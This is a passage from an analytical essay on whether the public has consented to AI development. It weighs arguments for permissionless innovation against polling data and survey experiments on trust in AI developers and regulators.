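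The severity of the cost problem depends on which systems the law covers. A law that covered only the largest and most capable systems would hardly affect the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. A threshold high enough to exempt every start-up might also exempt some dangerous systems.

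Critics who want more regulation also distrust the companies' part in writing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

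Karpf's best example is the plan for outside evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits in the same office and earns $80,000 will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company. Bank supervisors work inside banks without these problems, Karpf argues, because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. By November, Amodei was asking for a law requiring evaluators, which answers part of this criticism but doesn't settle who would employ them.

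Sacks and Karpf both distrust a law that Amodei designed, but Sacks would leave the companies freer, while Karpf wants the government to write its own rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Someone whose only objection is that nobody asked the public could accept any of these outcomes, including Amodei's law, if elected representatives had been free to rewrite it or vote it down.

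## The view that public opposition is a poor guide

Someone can believe OpenAI was right to release ChatGPT while accepting that nobody voted for it and that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. They may think people judge new technology badly before they have lived with it, and that requiring inventors to win public support first would have blocked many things people now depend on. They can also point out that the public uses AI more every year despite its worries.

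### Allowed by default

The policy analyst Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, has made the best-known case for permissionless innovation. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. A person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud has still committed fraud, so prosecutors don't need a licensing system for chatbots. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists permissionless innovation among several possible approaches to AI, and says that under it the government would also help companies regulate themselves through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

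One argument is that nobody knows enough in advance to write good rules. Winter and Bullock give the example of solar power. For more than a decade, forecasters kept predicting that its growth would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. At that rate an industry becomes more than nine times as large in ten years, so a law that suited it at the start would probably fit badly by the end. A public vote on chatbots in 2021 would have had the same weakness, since hardly anyone knew what they would be able to do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, grants that legislating early for a new technology is sometimes sensible, but argues that the instinct to do so is more often stronger than the reasons for it.

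Defenders also appeal to history. Truth on the Market's *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025) argues that laws encouraging experimentation led to the new firms and kinds of work that followed semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. Those laws included liability rules, under which a company could act without asking but had to pay for the damage it did.

Liability works well for ordinary harm, but it can't deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for. If an AI disaster killed a million people, and courts valued each life at the usual American figure of $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after paying a tenth of that, so the other $9 trillion gives it no further financial reason to be careful. If the disaster caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim or pay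 it.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepts that the case for precaution is better when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm has to meet all five conditions, a 5% chance of extinction doesn't qualify, because 5% isn't highly probable. But the citizen in the earlier bet should refuse any risk above about 1%, because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain.

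Allowing companies to release products without asking first is a sensible rule for most AI products. If a translation app is bad, its customers complain or leave, and the company fixes it. The case for this rule is much weaker for superhuman AI, because people might not get a chance to recover from the first serious failure.

### The cost of waiting

Voters and regulators notice the harm from deploying a technology too quickly much more easily than the harm from deploying it too slowly. Newspapers name a patient killed by a faulty diagnostic tool, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a better tool arrived two years late. Voters and regulators may therefore insist on delays that lead to deaths.

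Suppose an AI tool for reading medical scans would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 4,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Two years of testing would reveal any fault. Releasing the tool now would save 2,000 extra people if it has no fault, so the expected gain over waiting is 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = 1,400 lives. If people remember scandals better than statistics, they might still demand the testing.

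If the fault would kill 40,000 people, however, the same sum comes to 1,800 − 4,000 = −2,200, and testing is the better choice. The harm caused by delay is a good argument for quick release when the worst outcome is limited, but people who want to delay superhuman AI are thinking of a worst outcome with no such limit.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled people on a question close to the scanning example. Respondents were asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% chose the less accurate reader, the kind of preference that worries defenders of fast deployment. The 81% may well have been right, since two readers can catch each other's mistakes.

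### Alarms that faded

People have feared many technologies that turned out well. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because the experiments might create new diseases. Two years later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. The feared epidemics never came, and from 1982 diabetics could inject insulin made by engineered bacteria.

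But this alarm faded after scientists paused their work, wrote safety rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. Cambridge also asked a panel of residents to review the work, and the panel recommended letting it resume with extra safeguards. The episode supports asking the public first at least as much as it supports ignoring public opposition.

Lists of alarms that faded also leave out the ones that came true, because people remember those as scandals. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. In countries that had already allowed it, thousands of children were born with severe deformities. Under a rule of permission by default, American pharmacies would have sold it too. Thierer's favourite counterexample is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive precaution killed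 in the United States.

### Competition with China

ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself out of AI leadership* attributes American dominance in technology to innovation by default, and warns that lawmakers are abandoning it, with more than 600 AI bills in 2024. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. If Chinese companies carried on while American ones waited, Americans might face the same dangers with less power to reduce them. Voters who think only about what American companies should do could miss this risk.

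Many Americans have thought about competition with China and give it less weight than Trump does. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two. When a Public First poll for Politico made people choose, they split fairly evenly.

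Competition with a foreign rival is a poor reason not to ask the public about AI, though it may be a good reason for them to approve of it. Congress still votes on the defence budget every year, with China in mind. A company can also develop a system, and even supply it to the military, without selling it to everyone else. The defenders' best reply is that selling chatbots pays for the research, so slower deployment would in time slow development too.

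### Use as a form of consent

In late 2024, 50% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool. By the summer of 2026, 72% had, and 27% used AI every day, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports an online survey of 5,154 people. A defender can treat this as ongoing public approval, because people have looked at the product and chosen it, even if they complain to pollsters. Chauncey Starr made the same inference when he took accident records as evidence of the risks people accept.

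Using AI doesn't seem to stop people worrying about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users and 50% of all adults were worried about AI. The share of adults who were angry about it rose from 19% to 30% while use grew. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

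The defenders' best evidence comes from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 19% | 65% |

NORC's respondents could be both hopeful and worried, so these figures don't contradict Rutgers'. The figures may mean that people come to like AI by using it, or that people who already liked it started using it sooner. A rough calculation favours the second explanation. Among all the users in the table, about 47% expected AI to make society better, 28 points more than among people who never used it. If use had caused the whole gap, the 22-point rise in use that Rutgers measured should have raised optimism nationally by about 6 points. But Rutgers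 found that overall confidence in AI had barely moved from 46%. This is only suggestive, because the two surveys asked different questions and bad news about AI could have cancelled out a real effect.

### Why people use what they would vote to restrict

Someone who opens a chatbot agrees to give the company money or data in return for answers, but not to what chatbots do to the job market, schools or public safety, because those effects depend on what everyone else does.

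For some people, the exchange is hardly voluntary. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A worker who can avoid AI only by resigning is in a similar but milder position.

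Even people with a free choice can reasonably use a product they want the law to restrict. Suppose 100 freelance copywriters compete for the same clients. Any writer who uses a chatbot finishes sooner and earns an extra $50 a week, but also costs every other writer $1 a week, because clients come to expect faster work for less money.

| Change in one writer's weekly income | Nobody else uses it | The other 99 use it |
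|---|---|---|
| The writer uses the chatbot | +$50 | −$49 |
| The writer refuses | $0 | −$99 |

Whatever the others do, each writer is $50 better off using the chatbot. So all of them use it, and each ends up $49 a week poorer than if none of them had. All 100 would vote for a rule against it, though someone who looked only at their behaviour would conclude that they liked it. People can therefore use AI and oppose it without being confused or hypocritical. The rule might still be unfair to clients, who would pay more and wait longer.

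The same reasoning applies in schools. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but a student who thinks chatbots are ruining education may still use one if classmates do and the teacher grades them against each other. Refusing to use AI makes even less difference to the risk of a catastrophe, since a company with hundreds of millions of customers will not change its plans when one leaves.

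People also seem to distinguish between using AI and letting it make decisions about them. Rutgers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each, fewer than 10% of people would let AI decide without human supervision, and 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out altogether.

Rising use is still good evidence that people find AI useful, which counts against the view that its benefits are imaginary. In the earlier bet, it shows that b is above zero for most users, but it doesn't show how large a p they would accept.

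### How polls can exaggerate opposition

Defenders of fast deployment have good reason to be wary of polls. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 86% of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac polled in September 2026 supported independent safety standards for AI, even if they slowed development. When Rutgers asked people that summer to choose between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, only 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal.

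Some of the 27-point difference must be real, because safety standards sound milder than strict regulation. But Rutgers also gave people a respectable reason to choose the other side, while the only drawback Quinnipiac mentioned was slower development, which most Americans would consider a benefit. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure.

Quinnipiac's March poll found an even bigger gap between two questions. 70% of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities in the country, while 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. These answers are consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine in ten expected to keep theirs. But a headline about the first question would make the public seem much more frightened than a headline about the second.

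Agreement bias is another problem, and it may have affected the Chinese answers to Edelman's survey. Suppose 10% of people agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, and of the rest, 55% think AI is moving too fast and 45% think it isn't. If a pollster asks people whether they agree that AI is moving too fast, 10 + 0.9 × 55 = 59.5% will say yes. If the pollster instead asks whether they agree that it is not, 10 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5% will say yes, so either side can claim a majority.

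This can't explain the main results on pace, because Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC all asked people to choose between "too fast" and other answers. People may also favour whichever answer they hear first, so AP-NORC reverses the order of the answers for half the sample in at least one of its regular questions (AP-NORC, 2026). A campaigning sponsor can't explain AP-NORC's results either, because the Associated Press and NORC paid for the poll, and 64% chose "too fast", about the same as in the other polls.

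In the same poll, 73% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. General pessimism may well raise the level of concern about AI, but it can't account for the large increase in 2023. AP-NORC's "wrong direction" figure rose three points, from 71% in December 2022 to 74% in August 2023. Over roughly the same months, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose fourteen points.

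### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

People can state an opinion without giving anything up, and few Americans seem to have voted mainly on the issue of AI in November 2026. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote, and EconoTimes reported the results.

| Issue | Among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
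| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

People could name as many issues as they liked, which probably makes AI look more important to them than it is. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% who included inflation and the cost of living. When voters had to name a single top issue on election day, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Data centres did somewhat better than one might expect in a Gallup poll, where 30% of registered voters said that building them was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the war in Iran.

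A defender may conclude that the opposition is broad but shallow, and that a politician can safely ignore it. This is quite plausible as a prediction about politicians. But people who consider AI less important than the price of groceries may still have a considered opinion about it, just as a family with unpaid bills may object to a new motorway behind their house.

An election is also a bad way to learn what voters want done about AI, because each voter casts one vote for a candidate's whole programme. Even a voter who cared only about AI would have had trouble choosing. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. This weakens the previous section's argument that voters have already authorised AI by electing a Congress that leaves it alone.

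The low priority people give this issue is one reason to be cautious about the polls. People who seldom think about an issue are more likely to make up an answer on the spot, so the wording of the question affects their answers more and a good argument may change their minds.

### Does the opposition come from ignorance?

If people opposed AI because they knew little about it, companies could reasonably expect opposition to fade as people learned more. Quinnipiac's March poll included a question about how much people knew about AI, which allows a comparison between those who said they knew more and those who said they knew less.

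| How much people say they know | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| Think its leaders don't represent their interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |

The people who claimed to know most were the most likely to be very concerned, much as the highest scorers in the Future of Life Institute's survey were the most opposed to superhuman AI. Those who claimed to know most were also far more excited than the people who knew hardly anything. So ignorance may explain why some people see little to like in AI, but it doesn't explain the concern. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 69% of the people who knew hardly anything said they didn't know enough to judge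 the leaders. Nearly all of the rest thought the leaders didn't represent their interests.

Respondents to a Rutgers survey judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got an average of 48% right. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. Both groups could have done about as well by guessing, if they had to give an answer for every statement. If this ignorance disqualified opponents' opinions, it would disqualify supporters' opinions too, because the people who use AI most know just as little.

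Experts also have an advantage on only some parts of the question. An engineer can judge better than a truck driver how likely a system is to fail. But whether a 2% risk is worth taking for cheaper services depends on what a person values, and the engineer has no special authority on that.

### An experiment with algorithmic bosses

Comparing people who already know different amounts about AI can't show what would happen if they learned more or got used to it. Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested both in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

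Margalit and Raviv recruited the workers in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a first survey, the workers said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human official to decide matters such as where police should patrol, who should get food stamps and who should get parole. The researchers then offered more work. One job paid $1 for cataloguing short texts. The other paid $3 for rating the tone of comments, and the researchers described it as suitable for people good at seeing the bigger picture. Most people would prefer the second job.

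Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of the human resources team had supposedly chosen them for it. The researchers had decided both at random, and everyone did the same work, rating eight comments by experts. Some workers read mostly favourable comments about AI, others read mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days after that, the workers received a survey that repeated the questions about algorithms in government. It appeared to come from a different employer so that they would not connect it with the job.

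Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on the workers' views about AI in government, even among those the algorithm had turned down for the better job. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human one, so they had noticed the algorithm. The result is evidence against both the hope that people will come to accept AI simply by encountering it and the idea that opponents are generalising from one bad experience. But the workers encountered the algorithm only in a single task of about eight minutes, and years of working under one might have a different effect.

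Workers who read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments raised support among workers who had started out sceptical. Unfavourable comments lowered it among those who had started out favourable, but made little difference to those who were already sceptical. Neither kind changed opinion much on parole, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

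Workers who read favourable comments most often picked claims about AI's accuracy and about safer workplaces as the most persuasive. Very few chose the claim that human decision-makers get tired or emotional. Workers who read unfavourable comments were most persuaded by those about racial discrimination and the use of data about groups to judge individuals.

So some opposition comes from not having heard the case for AI, and the favourable comments had a somewhat larger effect overall than the unfavourable ones. But people who know little about AI have usually not heard the whole case against it either. A company that wanted a better-informed public would have to accept some of its supporters changing their minds. The experiment was also about algorithms in government, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so it can't show how people would respond to arguments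 about superhuman AI or the companies building it.

In 2023, the Democrats and Republicans in the experiment had similar views on AI in government, but Margalit and Raviv warned that this might not last. Rutgers later found signs of a change. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but by the summer of 2026 the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The two groups are unlikely to have learned opposite facts about AI in under two years, so many people were probably reacting to politics. That is a better reason than ignorance to doubt that their confidence is a judgement about AI. The groups differed much less on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

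## What survey experiments show when the developer changes

Ordinary polls can't show how many people would accept AI from a different developer. In a survey experiment, a researcher can describe the same AI system to everyone and change only who is in charge of it. Several research teams have run roughly this kind of experiment, and changing who was in charge usually moved opinion a little. In the one experiment that measured both trust and support, it moved trust much more. But none of these teams changed only the builder of a frontier AI system.

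### What random assignment adds

Suppose 2,000 people answer a survey about a new AI system. Half of them, chosen at random, read a description in which a private company plans to release it. The other half read the same description with a public university in place of the company. If 40% of the first group and 55% of the second support the release (these numbers are invented), the change of developer caused the 15-point difference. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points.

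This works because respondents are randomly assigned to the version they read. Each half contains about the same share of Democrats, engineers, daily ChatGPT users and people who strongly dislike Elon Musk, so these traits can't explain the gap between the two halves' answers.

Researchers call this a vignette experiment, a survey in which people read randomly varied descriptions of a case. Its main weakness is that a few words can change more than the researcher intended. People who read "university" may also imagine a slower release, a lower price and more safety testing. The 15 points would then include the effect of these assumptions, and a university that behaved exactly like a company might not get those points.

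### How to read a marginal mean

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals that vary at random on several features at once. The researcher then reports a marginal mean for each feature, which is the average support for all proposals with that feature, whatever their other features.

The table gives an invented example about rules for AI. Each percentage in the middle shows how often people chose that kind of proposal when it was one of the two offered.

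| | Government writes the rules | Companies write the rules | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules aim at safety | 58% | 54% | 56% |
| Rules aim at innovation | 46% | 42% | 44% |
| Marginal mean | 52% | 48% | |

The marginal mean for safety is 56%, the average of 58% and 54%. That is 12 points above the marginal mean for innovation, while the marginal mean for government is 4 points above the one for companies. So in this example, changing the purpose of the rules affects support three times as much as changing who writes them. The overall average is always 50%, because people have to choose one proposal from each pair.

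A marginal mean of 56% measures how often people chose proposals that aim at safety, not how many people want safety. Suppose 12% of people always choose the safety proposal and the other 88% choose at random. In pairs where only one proposal aims at safety, that proposal wins 12 + 44 = 56% of the time. A small gap can therefore come from a few people with firm views or from many people with weak ones.

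### Who should write the rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest experiment of this type. They surveyed 14,239 adults online in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international.

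People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but government proposals only about 3 points more often than those from technology firms. In many pairs, both proposals had the same purpose or the same author, so that feature could not affect the choice. The results imply that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time when the purposes differed, and government over technology firms about 52.5% of the time when the authors differed.

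The preference for government was weak in other ways too. When people rated each proposal from 1 to 7, putting technology firms in charge lowered the average rating by 0.07 points. Proposals listed first won 55.8% of the time. When only one proposal in a pair came from the government, it gained less than half the advantage that being listed first gave. Order was random, so it did not distort the other results. The preference for government also grew as people worked through the survey, from only about half a percentage point in the first of the three topics they saw. Many respondents may not have thought about who should regulate AI until the survey asked them repeatedly.

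The countries differed a good deal.

| Gap in how often people chose each | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 |

The safety gaps in India and China are too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and so are the gaps between government and firms in India and South Africa. China is the only country where people clearly cared more about who regulates than about the purpose. Edelman had found that most Chinese respondents trusted chief executives on AI, which suggests that people can trust companies and still want the state to supervise them.

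Lundgren and Tallberg found that the features' effects roughly add up, so we can estimate the appeal of each combination from its parts. By this estimate, if the rules were national, Americans would choose safety rules written by technology firms about 57% of the time and innovation rules written by the government about 43%. This counts against the idea that Americans object to AI mainly because companies control it. If that were their main objection, they should prefer almost any government rules to rules that companies write for themselves.

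But Lundgren and Tallberg varied who regulates AI, not who builds it. Readers could assume that the same companies were making the same products in every version, and they had no way to say they wanted a public laboratory to take over from OpenAI. The small American gap could also come from distrust of companies and distrust of government canceling out, since most Americans have little faith in the government's ability to supervise AI. Lundgren and Tallberg did find that people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government rules.

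People with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs also cared 8.5 points less about safety than people with none of these, and leaned 8.6 points more towards government. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. If they find the same result, the demand for government control may come more from the professional classes than from the people most worried about AI's dangers.

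### Trust in companies and support for regulation

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, and Americans averaged 5.4 out of 7. In the main analysis, trust in technology firms had no statistically significant relationship with support for regulation. In a second version of the analysis, people who trusted the firms were slightly more likely to support it. If people wanted regulation because they distrusted the firms, those who trusted them would be expected to want less of it.

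This analysis compared people who saw AI as equally risky, which could hide part of the effect of trust, because in Siegrist's model trust works partly by making a technology seem less risky. People who trusted technology firms did tend to see less risk in AI, with a correlation of −0.37. But the correlation between trust in the firms and support for regulation was only 0.04 before any adjustment, so the comparison can't have hidden much.

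*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a different pattern in Americans' views on slowing AI development: people who trusted private companies were less likely to support it. Both results could be true, since someone who trusts Google may welcome rules but see no need for a delay. Neither study assigned trust at random, so neither can show that trust changed anyone's mind about policy.

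Trust did affect which regulator people preferred. Respondents with a lot of confidence in technology companies preferred government rules less strongly than respondents with little confidence, but even the more confident group slightly preferred the government.

### Public and private AI in India

Researchers in India came closer to changing the developer itself. They recruited 192 students, 108 from a leading technology institute and 84 from a leading law institute, and gave each of them a paper survey in a lecture hall. The survey described six uses of AI:

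- facial recognition to prevent thefts at cash machines
- detection of skin cancer
- a language model to help judges reach decisions
- facial recognition to catch people who travel on the metro without a ticket
- software that filters hate speech for internet providers
- a tool that estimates risk when judges decide on bail

Half the students saw six cases in which the public sector was responsible for the AI, and the other half saw the same cases with the private sector responsible. Both versions of each description covered the same benefits and risks. Students rated their support from 1 to 5.

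Support was higher for the public version in five of the six cases, after adjusting for the students' backgrounds. In the two court cases, a high court would use the tool in both versions and only the developer changed, but the students still preferred the public developer. This is among the best evidence that some people object to the developer and not just to the technology.

In their comments, several students worried that private companies would sell data or raise prices, and one expected private hospitals to charge so much for AI diagnosis that the gap between rich and poor would widen. Some of the apparent objection to private developers may therefore be an objection to the prices students expected them to charge, and a company that kept its prices low might have lost less support.

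Filtering hate speech was the exception. The law students as a group rated the private version higher, and some worried that a government would use such a filter to silence its critics. These students seem to have asked which developer was more likely to abuse a particular tool. People who think this way could want a public developer for medical AI and a private one for a chatbot that discusses politics.

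The study has serious limits. The students volunteered, came from elite institutions and mostly lived in cities. Among the law students, only one of the six differences was statistically significant, perhaps because the study included so few law students. Earlier research suggests that Indians have more confidence in their government's handling of AI than people in many Western countries have in theirs. In the seven-country experiment, Indians as a whole showed no clear preference between government and technology firms as regulators. An American version of this study could produce quite different results.

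### Adding AI to the same institution

Another way to separate the technology from the people in charge is to keep the institution the same and add AI to it. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) reports an experiment that did this between July 2020 and April 2021. Some Americans said how much they trusted the people in charge of American companies to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The same comparison covered police precincts, hospitals and government agencies. Answers ran from 1 to 7, and anything above 4 counted as trust.

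| | Trust without AI | Trust with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Trust in companies and hospitals fell by about the same amount when they used AI, although people trusted hospitals much more to begin with. Trust in the police, the most trusted of the four, fell the most. So people also minded AI when institutions other than companies used it, and at least some of their dislike was for the technology, or for what they imagined it doing.

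Oddly, trust in government agencies, the least trusted institutions, rose slightly when they used AI. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. This would make sense if people average their feelings about the institution and the technology. Using AI would then lower the score of an institution they like more than AI and raise the score of one they like less. The gap between the most and least trusted institutions did shrink, from about 1.5 points to 0.8. But averaging can't fully explain the results, since the police fell below the hospitals by more than their starting scores would predict. People may have been thinking of facial recognition and wrongful arrests.

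Some of the loss of trust had little to do with AI in particular. Collins and Jones also tested other tools, including smartphone apps, which lowered trust in companies by 0.23 points, more than half the drop for AI. Training against unconscious bias lowered it by 0.47 points, slightly more than AI did. Perhaps any mention of a new tool makes some people wonder what the company intends. For the police, however, AI lowered trust clearly more than apps did (0.80 points against 0.21).

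These answers predate ChatGPT, when fewer people had used AI, and they concern institutions that use AI. They measure trust in the people in charge rather than support for their plans. Collins and Jones also asked about academic teams and research laboratories that develop AI, which would have been more relevant here, but their article analyses only the four institutions in the table.

### A local sheriff or the FBI

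Testing whether more trust brings more support requires changing who is in charge and measuring both trust and support. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues did this with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Some people read that their local sheriff's office was considering an AI tool, while others read that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was considering the same tool. Everyone also read that some researchers thought such tools made errors and invaded privacy.

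| Sheriff compared with FBI, on a 5-point scale | Difference |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 |
| Willingness to pay more tax for it | +0.14 |
| Willingness to share personal data with it | +0.12 |
| Support for the plan | +0.07 |

Putting the sheriff in charge instead of the FBI raised trust nearly four times as much as it raised support, and the rise in support was small enough that it could be due to chance. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, so both averages leaned toward opposition. On Siegrist's account, people who trusted the sheriff more should also have supported the plan more, but they did so only slightly. If the same were true of frontier AI, a much more trusted developer might gain only a modest number of new supporters.

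The average combines results that differed by party. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some respondents may have been choosing between political camps. A public AI laboratory could have the same problem if people associated it with whichever party was in power.

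Schiff and colleagues also told half their respondents that the agency did not yet have the money or expertise to use the tool fully. This made no detectable difference to trust or support, even though institutional trust is supposed to include a belief that the organisation is competent. Respondents may have relied on their general impression of the sheriff or the FBI. If people judge AI developers the same way, a company will gain little by publishing evidence of its competence.

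Both agencies belong to the government, so this experiment can't show what would happen if a public body replaced a private one. It also varied who would use the tool and didn't specify who built it.

Other researchers have kept the developer the same and changed the safeguards. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a technology company whose largest AI model had feelings of some kind. Some read that the company had safeguards to prevent the model from suffering, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. What people read about safeguards explained roughly 12% of the variation in their support for the project, while whether they were AI researchers or members of the public explained about 1%. So what a company does can make a large difference to people's opinions, even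 when the developer stays the same. But these safeguards protected the AI, and people may react differently to safeguards that protect them.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Most of the experiments above used fairly ordinary AI tools. In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults about systems that match or exceed human abilities. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing such systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10.

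People then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" these systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, no oversight, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an actual arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

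Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as meaning no opinion, and many people probably meant it that way. But people who think nobody should operate such a system would naturally choose it too, because the survey had no separate option for that view. The answer would therefore have combined undecided people with people who want the technology banned, which makes it harder to distinguish objections to the technology from objections to the developer.

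Everyone in this survey saw the same options, so it was not an experiment that varied who operated an AI system. It shows whom people say they prefer, but not whether they would accept a system from that operator that they would refuse from a company. People who thought oversight was more important were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a partnership of several countries, but either view could have come first. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended to choose American firms or the American government.

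In other polls, too, no operator or overseer was the choice of most people. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters most often wanted treaties, international bodies and non-governmental organisations to manage AI risk, while fewer chose technology companies or national governments. In August 2026, Just Capital (2026), an organisation that rates large companies, asked 1,000 adults who should oversee AI. Of these, 18% chose an industry coalition and 20% weren't sure. Among daily users of AI, 29% chose an industry coalition.

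People may also care less about whether a developer is private than about what kind of business it is. Koladi (2021), in *Consumer Demand for Genome-Edited Crops*, surveyed 1,573 American consumers about foods from gene-edited plants. Respondents trusted American start-ups and universities as developers more than multinational corporations, although start-ups and multinationals are both private and both need profits. Researchers who compare a "private company" with a "public laboratory" should therefore specify the company's size, because people may be reacting to that.

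### The experiment that would settle more

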